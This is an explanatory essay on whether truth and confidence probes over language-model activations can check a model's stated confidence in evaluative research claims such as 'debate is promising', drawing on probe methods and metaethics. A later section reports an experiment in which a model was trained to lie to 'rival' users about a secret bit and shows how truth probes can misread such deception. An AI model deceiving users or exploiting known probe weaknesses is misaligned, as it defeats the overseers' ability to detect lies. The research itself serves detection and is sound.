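# Truth and confidence probes applied to evaluative research claims

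## What a probe reads, and what an evaluative research claim says

Truth probes and confidence probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A truth probe separates true statements from false ones. A confidence probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct, or how much its answers vary across attempts. Researchers developed both mostly on material with an answer key, such as geography, translation and quiz questions, but claims about research often have no answer key. Suppose somebody asks a model about an approach to AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend), and the model replies that it is 80% sure the approach is promising. Could a probe check that reply against the model's internal state?

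The question has become practical because AI systems now do much of the research inside the companies that build them. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and it means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 a system would also find the problem and decide what work to do, and Anthropic found no such case in the work it measured. Claude agents rated the roughly 15,000 activities themselves, as Vlădescu (2026) explains in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*, so the index already relies on an AI system's judgment of research. The closest thing to an outside check is the *Independent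 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by the nonprofit evaluator METR. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and human researchers were still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Alignment research may be affected early, because under a rule of 30 November, described in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days but exempts alignment and safety work.

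### From a sentence to a score

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Users see only the generated text, not the vectors inside the model, which are called activations.

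The standard example of a truth probe comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Marks and Tegmark worked mainly with LLaMA-13B, a 2023 Meta model that is far behind today's systems. One of their datasets holds 1,496 statements about cities and countries, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". For each statement, they recorded the activations at layer 13 of 40, over the full stop that ends the sentence. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, so the activations can carry information about all of it. Experiments in which they copied activations from one run into another also pointed to this position. Each statement thus became a list of 5,120 numbers labelled true or false.

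A linear probe turns such a list into a score:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total w·x + b to a score between 0 and 1, and a total of 0 gives 0.5. For example, if x = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. Fitting a probe means choosing w and b without changing the language model.

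Logistic regression chooses w and b to minimise the average penalty over the training statements. The penalty is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so a true statement that scores 0.01 gets a penalty of about 4.6, while one that scores 0.4 gets about 0.9. Marks and Tegmark trained on 80% of each dataset, which for the cities dataset means about 1,200 statements and 5,120 weights. With that many weights, some choice of w would almost always separate the training statements perfectly, even if the labels were random. Accuracy on the training statements therefore means very little, and the useful measure is accuracy on the 20% not used in training.

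The other usual method skips the optimiser. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and takes the difference:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average for true statements and μ₋ the average for false ones. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. They also centred their activations on zero and left b out, because they wanted the truth direction (the line in activation space along which true and false statements separate) and had less interest in the best cut-off point.

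The two methods can place that line differently. For example, a model with only two activations might encode truth along the first and another feature, such as how familiar the city is, along the diagonal. A statement with truth value t (+1 or −1) and familiarity f then has activations (t + f, f). If familiar cities are equally common in true and false statements, the average activations of the two groups differ by (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. Logistic regression finds weights near (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels f and leaves t. These weights separate true from false statements better, but they don't point along truth.

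Marks and Tegmark correct for this by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of Σ, the matrix describing how the activations vary together within each group: w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). In the toy case this gives (1, −1) again, and they prove that under mild assumptions w matches the logistic regression direction on average. They used the corrected version on statements of the kind they had trained on and the plain difference of means everywhere else.

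It isn't obvious in advance which version will work better on a new kind of statement. In the toy case, a false statement about a very familiar city (t = −1, f = 3) has activations (2, 3). The corrected weights rightly score it as false, while the plain difference of means scores it as true. In the real model, however, the plain version transferred slightly better on average, although all the probes had trouble with some shifts as small as adding "not" to a sentence.

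### The measures

Two statistics describe how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's d is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. Neither statistic measures calibration, the match between probabilities and how often the claims turn out correct, so calibration needs a separate test. For example, a probe that gave every true statement 0.95 and every false one 0.90 would have a perfect AUROC, but 0.90 would be a terrible estimate of the chance that one of the false statements is true.

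Principal component analysis finds, without using labels, the directions along which a set of activations varies most. A plot of the first two gives a rough picture of the set. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, true and false statements about cities form separate clusters because the sentences differ in little except truth. In some of their messier datasets, the main directions track things like sentence structure.

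A probe can only show that some pattern in the activations correlates with truth. Researchers test whether the pattern affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and looking at what changes in the output. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a small group of activations along their truth directions, the models treated false statements in the prompt as true and true ones as false. A model that talks to people also has a persona, the character it is playing, which is a helpful assistant by default. A prompt can change the persona to a sceptical reviewer or a keen salesman, so a probe's score may depend on which one was active.

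### Three numbers for one reply

It is easy to run together a truth probe, a confidence probe and the model's stated confidence, since all three can produce a figure like 0.8. Take "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" again. A good truth probe gives it a score near 0. To build a confidence probe, a researcher puts questions to the model, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict the mark from the activations. Ask the model whether Zagreb is in Japan and it will very probably answer no, correctly, so a good confidence probe gives a score near 1. Both probes are working properly. One score concerns the statement and the other concerns the model's answer. (Some confidence probes predict instead how much the answer would change if the researcher asked the same question many times over. Building those takes no answer key.)

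A model states its confidence by generating text, computing a probability for each possible next token and producing a figure such as "80%". Training shaped which figure it produces, first on human writing and then often on the ratings of people who compared its responses. The model could therefore write "80%" because careful experts write such figures in similar contexts, whatever its activations encode about the claim.

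For the reply about the promising approach, a researcher might have a stated confidence of 0.8, a truth-probe score of 0.55 and a confidence-probe score of 0.7. The gap between these numbers doesn't necessarily mean the model is overstating its case. The truth probe was trained on statements about cities, so its low score might reflect how much a sentence about research differs from those statements. The three numbers might also measure different things, in which case they need not match.

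### What "promising" contains

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people can't check directly. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the side that argued better. The hope is that a false answer is easier to attack than to defend, so that a judge who could never have found the right answer alone can still recognise it. The claim to examine is this: *debate between AI systems is a promising way to supervise models more capable than their judges.*

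Part of the claim concerns present facts. Somebody who makes it presumably thinks that, in experiments so far, judges who watch debates have chosen the right answer more often than judges who hear a single adviser, at least on some tasks. Anyone with the results can check this.

Calling debate "promising" also makes predictions about models that don't exist yet, and about whether the judges' advantage will survive as the gap in ability grows. These predictions may eventually be tested, but many are conditional. For example, nobody can score "Debate would work if twenty good researchers spent three years on it" unless the researchers do that work.

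Two people can agree on every fact and every prediction and still part ways, because they differ over how much each outcome matters. Here is an invented case, in which both researchers accept the same probabilities:

| Outcome of more work on debate | Probability | Value to researcher A | Value to researcher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for models far beyond their judges | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| Helps with somewhat stronger models, then fails | 35% | 10 | 60 |
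| No useful result | 60% | 0 | 0 |

Debate has an expected value of 8.5 for A and 26 for B. Suppose both would call an approach promising only if its expected value were above 15, which is roughly what they expect from the other projects they could work on. Then B accepts the claim that debate is promising and A rejects it. A thinks a method that fails once the models become dangerous doesn't serve its purpose, while B thinks a few years of better supervision would give people time to find something else. More experiments on debate could change both their probabilities, but wouldn't directly settle this disagreement about value.

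The rest of an evaluative research claim is taste. One researcher likes debate because it has the clean structure of a two-player game, while another dislikes the idea of persuading judges and would rather study a model's internals. Taste is hard to isolate because some of it is experience that the researcher can't put into words. A researcher who says "I like tidy ideas" may be predicting that tidy ideas will hold up, because they have tended to in the past.

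A factual claim about debate can give a truth probe a definite target. One example is the claim that, in a given experiment, judges who watched two models debate chose the right answer more often than judges who heard one model argue alone. A model may not know whether this is true, and a later replication may go the other way, but somebody can read the results and label the sentence true or false. Marks and Tegmark limited "truth" to factual statements and built their main datasets from ones that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for their models to understand. A well-specified claim about an experiment can be uncontroversial and unambiguous, and it will usually be simple enough for a modern model. The claim that debate is promising is controversial and ambiguous however capable the model is.

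The probe's formula, w·x + b, doesn't reflect this difference. It has a value for any list of activations, so the probe scores the claim about debate just as it scores the one about Zagreb. The two sentences also have much the same grammar, with a subject followed by "is" and a description.

The model's "80% sure" has the same problem. It could be the chance that debate still helps judges when the debaters are far more capable than they are, which later experiments might test. It could be the chance that most informed researchers would call debate promising, which a survey could check today. It could be the chance that the total in a table like the one above clears the bar, but then someone has to choose whose values to use, and philosophers disagree about whether a claim that rests on values can be true or have a probability. Or the model may have used "80%" as people often do in conversation,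 to express approval of the idea, in which case the percentage isn't the probability of any event.

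## Whether an evaluative claim can be true or have a probability

Calling a claim 80% probable means that it has an 80% chance of being true, which only makes sense if the claim can be true or false. Nobody doubts that "Zagreb is in Japan" can be. Philosophers disagree about whether "stealing is wrong" and "Matisse is better than Picasso" can be, and "debate is a promising way to supervise models more capable than their judges" has something in common with both.

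Philosophers' answers mostly fall under four positions. Realists hold that there is a fact about whether debate is promising, which people can get right or wrong. Expressivists hold that people who call debate promising are expressing approval, which is neither true nor false. Relativists and contextualists hold that the claim is true or false only relative to somebody's standards. Error theorists hold that speakers mean to describe a fact, but that no such fact exists, so the claim is false. These positions were developed for morality and art, and they fit research claims less neatly because calling something promising is largely a prediction.

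### Whether somebody has to be wrong

Realism can start from a short proof. Suppose researcher B thinks debate is promising and researcher A thinks it isn't. If debate is promising, A believes something untrue. If it isn't, B does. Either way, one of them is mistaken. As the philosopher Max Kölbel points out in *Faultless Disagreement*, the proof needs only classical logic and two principles: that "it is true that p" holds exactly when p does, and that believing something untrue is a mistake. It therefore applies to disagreements on any topic. Kölbel also discusses Huw Price's argument for wanting disagreement to be a sign of error, which is that people would otherwise have little reason to argue, and arguing is one of the main ways they learn what others know.

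Kölbel thinks the proof goes too far. People who disagree about how many others are in the room will count again, while people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty usually stop there. A realist who treats the two cases alike can't explain the difference. A more moderate realist can say that both people reasoned flawlessly about sardines but one of them still has a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it's hard to see what makes a method flawless if it leads fully informed people to falsehoods. Schafer (2011), however, argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that the faultless disagreements people find in matters of taste are compatible with realism. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends the same conclusion for morality, provided that "faultless" describes how people formed their beliefs.

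Kölbel's puzzle mostly disappears for predictions. Two people who have read the same experiments and reasoned equally well can disagree about whether debate will help people judge much stronger models. In ten years one of them may turn out to be wrong, but neither was careless, because the evidence they needed didn't exist yet. The value part is harder for a realist. In the earlier invented case, A and B put very different values on a method that helps for a while and then fails. A realist has to hold that there is a right number, or at least a right range, and it isn't clear how anyone would find it.

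Faultless disagreement may be possible even about probabilities. In a footnote, Kölbel imagines Rob, who believes that Brazil will probably win the World Cup, and Mark, who doesn't. If probabilities are degrees of belief, and Rob and Mark started with different degrees of belief, both may have responded properly to the same evidence. Two researchers could likewise disagree without either being at fault, because they started with different views of how often supervision methods still work on larger models.

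### Approval, and the trouble with "if"

A. J. Ayer defended a blunt form of expressivism in *Language, Truth and Logic*. He argued that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and the rest shows disapproval, as a tone of horror would. On his view, "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing, and saying it is like writing "Stealing money!!"

Ayer reached this view by elimination. "Right" can't mean "generally approved of", because a person can say without contradiction that some generally approved actions aren't right. The same test rules out "approved of by me" and "likely to cause the most happiness". Ayer also rejected the idea that rightness is a special property people detect by intuition, because intuitions conflict and he saw no way to test which one is correct. He concluded that moral words describe nothing. His test also applies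 to research claims, since a person can say without contradiction that most experts call debate promising but it isn't. His objection to intuition applies only partly, because experiments can test some of what "promising" means.

Ayer distinguished expressing a feeling from reporting it. A person can express boredom through tone of voice, which is neither true nor false, or report it by saying "I am bored", which is true or false. If "debate is promising" reported the model's own attitude, a researcher could use a probe to check the report against the attitude. If the sentence only expresses the attitude, a probe might still detect the attitude, but the researcher would have no report to compare with it.

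The philosopher G. E. Moore had objected to a related view by saying that people obviously argue about values. Ayer denied this. He thought they argue about facts, such as someone's motives or an action's effects, hoping that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude, and that they resort to abuse when it doesn't. On this account, A and B could argue about whether debate has a 5% chance of full success, but once they agreed on that and the other probabilities, they would have nothing left to argue about.

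A more damaging objection concerns complex sentences. Philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Consider this inference:

- If debate is promising, the lab should fund it.
- Debate is promising.
- So the lab should fund it.

The inference is valid. But somebody who dislikes debate can accept the first line, so "debate is promising" doesn't express approval there. If it does in the second line, its meaning has changed and the inference equivocates, like one that confuses a river bank with a savings bank. Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, traces the difficulty to Ayer's view that "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common". The usual explanation of how complex sentences get their meaning starts from what the simple ones are about, or what would make them true. On Ayer's view, moral sentences aren't about anything and nothing would make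 them true, so expressivists need another explanation.

Later expressivists have tried to provide one. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012), Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" aims to explain all the fact-like features of moral talk without assuming moral facts. One strategy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* covers, is a logic of attitudes. Accepting the first line might mean disapproving of the combination of approving of debate and opposing the money for it. Someone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion then has attitudes that clash.

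Allan Gibbard described the content of a judgment by the pairs it rules out, where each pair consists of a way the world might be and a complete set of norms. Accepting that debate is promising rules out every pair in which the facts about debate fall short of what the norms require. This suggests how an expressivist could give "80%" a meaning, by dividing 100% among the pairs and adding up the share assigned to those in which debate meets the norms. Part of that number would reflect indecision about norms, which no experiment would remove.

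Kölbel doubts that this helps with disagreement. If expressivists recover ordinary logic, he can restate his proof without the word "true", because they will surely accept that it's a mistake to judge that p if not-p.

Any successful theory of evaluative language, including an expressivist one, must solve the Frege–Geach problem by accounting for how people negate evaluative sentences and reason with them. So if a probe's score falls when "not" is added to the sentence about debate, the model might be tracking either a fact about debate's promise or approval of debate. This is a particular worry for probes trained with a consistency loss, which rewards scores that fit together logically.

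### Standards that differ from person to person

Contextualists hold that what a sentence about value asserts depends on who says it, as with "I am hungry". Kölbel, who calls this view indexical relativism, lists several versions. "Matisse is better than Picasso" might mean that I prefer Matisse, that my standard of taste ranks him higher, that my group's standard does, or that the standard of the experts my society recognises does. If "debate is promising" means "debate meets my standard, given my values", one person can assert it and another deny it, and both can be right.

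One objection to contextualism is that the two speakers no longer disagree. Kölbel also objects that it can't account for changing one's mind. On Monday he believes that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he has changed his mind. He now wants to say that his first belief was false and his second true, since he did prefer Matisse at the time. A contextualist who equates the two beliefs can't allow this. Researchers talk the same way. Someone who gives up on debate after a bad result says "I was wrong to think it was promising", even though it did meet their standard at the time. *Faultless Disagreement Contextualism* (Davies, 2021) defends contextualism and argues that faultless disagreement doesn't depend on special words such as "tasty". That would suit "promising", which people sometimes use to make a forecast and sometimes to rank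 what matters.

Kölbel prefers to keep a single proposition whose truth varies between perspectives. On his view, "debate is promising" means the same for A and B but is true in B's perspective and false in A's, and people make a mistake when they believe something that isn't true in their own perspective. He compares this with the view that a tensed proposition, such as that it is raining, is true at some times and false at others. John MacFarlane defended a related account of tensed sentences, in which the truth of an utterance depends on when somebody evaluates it, and later extended this relativism to taste.

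Kölbel's best evidence is how people teach children to talk. A teacher who thinks chocolate ice cream isn't delicious will let a child believe that it is, but will correct a child who calls it delicious and never wants any. No teacher allows two correct answers to whether there are 25 chairs in the room. So beliefs about taste follow rules, but the rules don't require people to agree.

Critics reply that if neither side has to be wrong, the disagreement gives neither side a reason to reconsider, yet researchers often do reconsider when a respected colleague disagrees. A relativist can answer that the colleague may have noticed something that matters by the researcher's own standards, such as a flaw in an experiment. This answer probably applies to most arguments about research, but not to the one between A and B, who already agree on the facts.

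Relativism allows evaluative claims to have probabilities if the perspective is specified. For example, whether debate meets a particular standard under a given person's values is a factual question, and a model can assign 80% probability to an answer.

### The view that all such claims are false

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, error theorists and expressivists both deny that there are moral facts, but error theorists conclude that moral statements are false, while expressivists deny that they could be true or false in any substantial sense. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued that a moral claim implies a demand that binds everyone, whatever they want, and that such a demand would be unlike anything else known to exist. A common reply is that "you ought to believe what the evidence supports" also seems to bind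 people whatever they want, and few philosophers are willing to call that false.

Mackie also accepted that judgments relative to an agreed standard, such as marks in an examination, can be true or false. So on his view, the claim that debate is promising by a certain funder's criteria could be true. The claim that everybody ought to value debate, whatever they care about, would be false, and so would the same claim about every rival approach. A perfect truth probe would then score all these claims near 0, which wouldn't help anyone choose between the approaches.

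### Whether shared scientific standards settle the matter

Scientists share standards to a degree that people arguing about whether sardines taste good don't, so perhaps "promising" just means "promising by the standards of science". Thomas Kuhn's 1977 essay *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five standards for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is a theory's capacity to lead to new findings. Kuhn thought that all scientists use these standards but that they don't dictate a choice, because each is imprecise and they conflict. For example, Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense, because it needed one circle per planet rather than two to explain the rough features of planetary motion. But calculating a planet's actual position was about equally laborious in both systems, and consistency with the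 physics of the day favoured Ptolemy's.

*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* recounts a more formal worry from the philosopher Samir Okasha, who applied Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to rankings of theories. If each standard ranks the rival theories, no rule satisfying certain desirable conditions can combine the rankings into an overall one. The paper defends Kuhn's picture against this conclusion. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" here because it suggests that scientists choose their standards freely, as they might choose a political party. The objection fits the researcher whose liking for tidy ideas is really a prediction, and it would make that part of research taste a matter of fact.

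Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A drug company should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than a factory needs that its belt buckles are sound. Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid this judgment by reporting only a probability, because to report a probability of p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough.

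Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premises. A batch of polio vaccine might be intended for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability that it is free from active virus may be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. No single decision to accept that hypothesis can suit both the doctor and the vet, so the scientist should give them the probability and let each decide. Jeffrey denied that giving a probability involves accepting a hypothesis about it, but he admitted that his view had great difficulties. For example, it needs a satisfactory theory of probability, and it doesn't fit the way physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

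His advice applies easily to an AI model giving an opinion on research. The model should report the probability of each outcome and let the decision-maker judge whether the research is promising.

### One probability and two verdicts

An invented example shows what this changes. Suppose everybody agrees that an approach has a 0.6 chance of working in tests and, if it does, a 0.3 chance of scaling to much more capable models. The chance of both is

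0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

Two judges agree on every probability but disagree about whether an approach is promising. One requires this chance to be at least 0.15 and says yes, while the other requires at least 0.25 and says no.

Each judge may have set the right bar for their own situation, for example if success is worth 100 units to both and the best other use of the money is worth 15 to one and 25 to the other. Bars can also be far lower. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defends looking for knowledge that may not be obtainable. Jeffrey analyzes this case and finds that if the knowledge is valuable enough, looking for it is rational at a probability as low as 0.001.

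Suppose a model has all this information except which judge is asking, and it assigns an 80% probability to the judge with the lower bar. It could then correctly output 80% confidence that the approach is promising to whoever asked, while giving the approach an 18% chance of success. A user who took the 80% as the chance of success would be badly misled, even though the model's estimates were correct.

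### Five candidate targets

A probe's target is the property its score is supposed to measure, and the philosophical positions suggest different targets for "debate is promising". Extending the invented example shows how much these targets can differ. Debate still has a 0.18 chance of success, and ten experts accept that figure, but six of them use the 0.15 bar for "promising" and four use 0.25. The model agrees that debate is promising in 90% of conversations where a user asks. When the model can choose which project to work on, it always chooses an equally valuable project with a 0.22 chance of success over debate.

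| Target | Value in the invented case | Position that makes it sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | 1 or 0, depending on the correct bar | Realism, or relativism with a stated perspective |
| The model's assent | 0.9 | Expressivism |
| The verdict experts would give | 0.6 say yes | Contextualism about a community's standards |
| An observable outcome | 0.18 | Any of them |
| The model's own preference | 0 (it never chooses debate) | Contextualism about the speaker's preferences |

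Only a realist can use the truth of an evaluative claim as a probe's target without specifying whose standard applies. For a relativist, the claim is true or false only relative to a named perspective. For an error theorist, it is false whatever the approach, so its probability is 0.

Under any of the positions, a researcher can measure the model's assent, its disposition to agree with the claim. For an expressivist, accepting an evaluative claim consists in taking up an attitude, and there is no further fact that the attitude could get wrong, so assent is more than a sign of something else. A realist would treat the model's assent as testimony, which is only as reliable as the model's judgment.

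Expert verdicts correspond to Kölbel's version of contextualism about recognised experts. Ayer also allowed that "wrong" sometimes just describes what a society finds repugnant, and he counted such statements as ordinary sociology. But by Ayer's own test, "promising" can't usually mean "promising according to experts", because it makes sense to say the experts are mistaken. Someone who rejects contextualism can still use expert verdicts as a proxy.

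No side denies that there will be a fact about whether debate helps judges in a specified future experiment, and Jeffrey would have the model report only the probability that it will. The drawback is that the outcome doesn't include the bar, which the two judges disagreed about.

The model's preference matches the contextualist reading, on which "Matisse is better" means "I prefer Matisse". This preference can differ from what the model assents to, as in the table, because the model can agree with a sentence without giving anything up, whereas choosing debate means giving up the other project. Whether models have stable preferences at all is an empirical question.

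### Four standards for calling a state a belief

Finding a direction in the activations that matches one of these targets wouldn't show that the model believes the claim. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They designed the standards for factual matters, and only some apply fully to a claim that debate is promising.

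Accuracy requires the representation to be right only about questions where the model ought to know the answer and the researcher does know it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude much of philosophy and economics, along with future events and unsettled science. Claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "debate is promising" can't serve as test items. Similarly, someone learning an unknown language starts with sentences about whether it is raining before trying ones about monetary policy.

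A probe tested on uncontroversial evaluative judgments, such as "It is bad practice to train a model on its own test questions", might do well by picking up what people generally accept. A realist could accept the test labels as true, but the test would not distinguish truth from general acceptance. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same problem for factual statements, where "true" tends to coincide with "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community".

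Coherence requires that the representation respect logic and probability, cover compound sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. A model that gives an approach a 0.18 chance of both working in tests and scaling must give it at least a 0.18 chance of working in tests.

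The coherence test is harder to apply to evaluative words. An approach can be neither "promising" nor "unpromising", so the scores for the two needn't add up to 1. "Worth funding" and "worth a year of your life" look like paraphrases of "promising" but imply different standards, so a model that scores them differently may still be consistent. Passing the test wouldn't show much either, because properties other than truth can satisfy coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" can do so, and under a logic of attitudes, approval can too.

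Uniformity requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects. A researcher who trains a probe on cities and applies it to debate relies on this. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. For evaluative claims, nobody has the labels needed to check whether the transferred probe separates them correctly. If calling debate promising states a fact, we might expect the model to encode it along the same direction as other facts. A separate direction would not be a defect if the claim expresses an attitude. Neither result would settle the philosophical question, because the model learned from people who say "that's true" about both facts and values.

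Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a set of conditions for representation that makes the dependence on a fact explicit. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman measures the information by

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

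where H(z) is the entropy of z, meaning how uncertain its value is on average, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty left once R is known. Let z be whether an approach is promising. If error theory is right and no approach ever is, z never varies, H(z) is 0, and no state of any model can carry information about it. If Ayer is right, there is no z to put into the formula. The formula works without difficulty when z is what experts would say or how a future experiment turns out.

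Use requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a prompt about choosing an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. A researcher could similarly push the activations for "debate is promising" towards falsehood and see whether the model plans fewer debate experiments.

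After steering, a model might plan fewer debate experiments because it believes debate is less promising or because it likes debate less. Its predictions could help distinguish the two. If steering also lowered the model's forecast of how often judges will pick the right answer in the next debate experiment, it probably changed a belief about debate. If only the plans changed, it more likely changed a preference or the model's threshold for calling something "promising".

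## What training a truth probe fixes and what it leaves open

Steering requires a direction, which researchers usually get by training a probe on labelled statements. The labels determine how the probe should score statements like those in the training set, but much less about how it should score other kinds of statements, such as "debate is promising".

The formula w·x + b has a value for any input, even "Please shut the window" or a string of random letters, so a score is no evidence that a target exists, even if the score is extreme. Suppose true statements about cities have values around 2 and false ones around −2, which give scores of 0.88 and 0.12. If sentences about research have larger activations where the weights are large, one of them could have a value of 6 and score 0.998, although the training set contained nothing like it.

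### Two features, one set of labels

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first, t, is +1 for a true statement, −1 for a false one and 0 for a sentence that is neither. The second, a, measures approval and is +1 if the model is inclined to endorse the sentence and −1 if it is inclined to reject it. The training set contains easy statements about cities, and the model endorses all the true ones and rejects all the false ones, so (t, a) is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for every training statement.

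Now give the probe a sentence with t = 0 and a = +1. An expressivist would put "debate is promising" in this class if the model endorses it. Here are the totals for three sets of weights, with b = 0:

| Weights | True statement (1, 1) | False statement (−1, −1) | "Debate is promising" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The three probes fit the training labels equally well, and so does any other pair of weights that adds up to 1. Testing on new statements about cities doesn't distinguish them, because t and a are equal there too. But on the sentence about debate, their sigmoid scores are 0.5, 0.73 and 0.62.

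Standard training methods do select one of these probes. The difference of means is (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which weights the two features equally. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights also weights them equally, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. In both cases, the equal weighting doesn't depend on which feature represents truth. If the model encoded approval three times as strongly, with activations (t, 3a), the difference of means would be (2, 6). A true statement about a city would then have a total of 20, and the sentence about debate would have a total of 18 from approval alone.

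The researcher can fix this by adding statements on which t and a differ, such as popular misconceptions that the model endorses (t = −1, a = +1). Only the weights (1, 0) fit both these statements and the original ones. The sentence about debate then has a total of 0 and a score of 0.5. But a factual statement that the model is completely unsure about might also score 0.5, so the researcher still couldn't tell a claim with no truth value from one with an unknown truth value.

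### When two labels always agree

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls complete agreement between two candidate labels "perfect aliasing" and uses a simple game to show how badly it can mislead. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

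Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, with rewards until it lied to every rival, and fitted a truth probe on conversations with allies only. In those conversations, the true bit is also the answer the model should give, so a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer are the same probe. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

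At the final layer, the probe's AUROC for truth in conversations with rivals was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. The probe ranked cases almost perfectly backwards, so its scores still carried the information, though someone who took it for a truth probe might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Jayabahu fitted a second probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, and it reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit retained from the prompt.

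The labels also didn't determine which property the ally-only probe would follow. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

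The remedy requires labelled cases in which the candidate targets disagree. Nobody can label the truth of claims like "debate is promising" without first choosing whose standard applies. Some of the other targets are easier to separate. A researcher can record which research claims a model endorses, ask experts about the same claims, and examine those on which the model and the experts differ. If the probe's score follows the model's endorsements on those claims, the probe isn't measuring expert opinion.

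### The trouble with "not", and its repair

Negation caused an early failure of the same kind. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs, one that trained a probe on labelled statements and one that used no labels. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways. In particular, a probe trained on plain statements could fail on statements containing "not".

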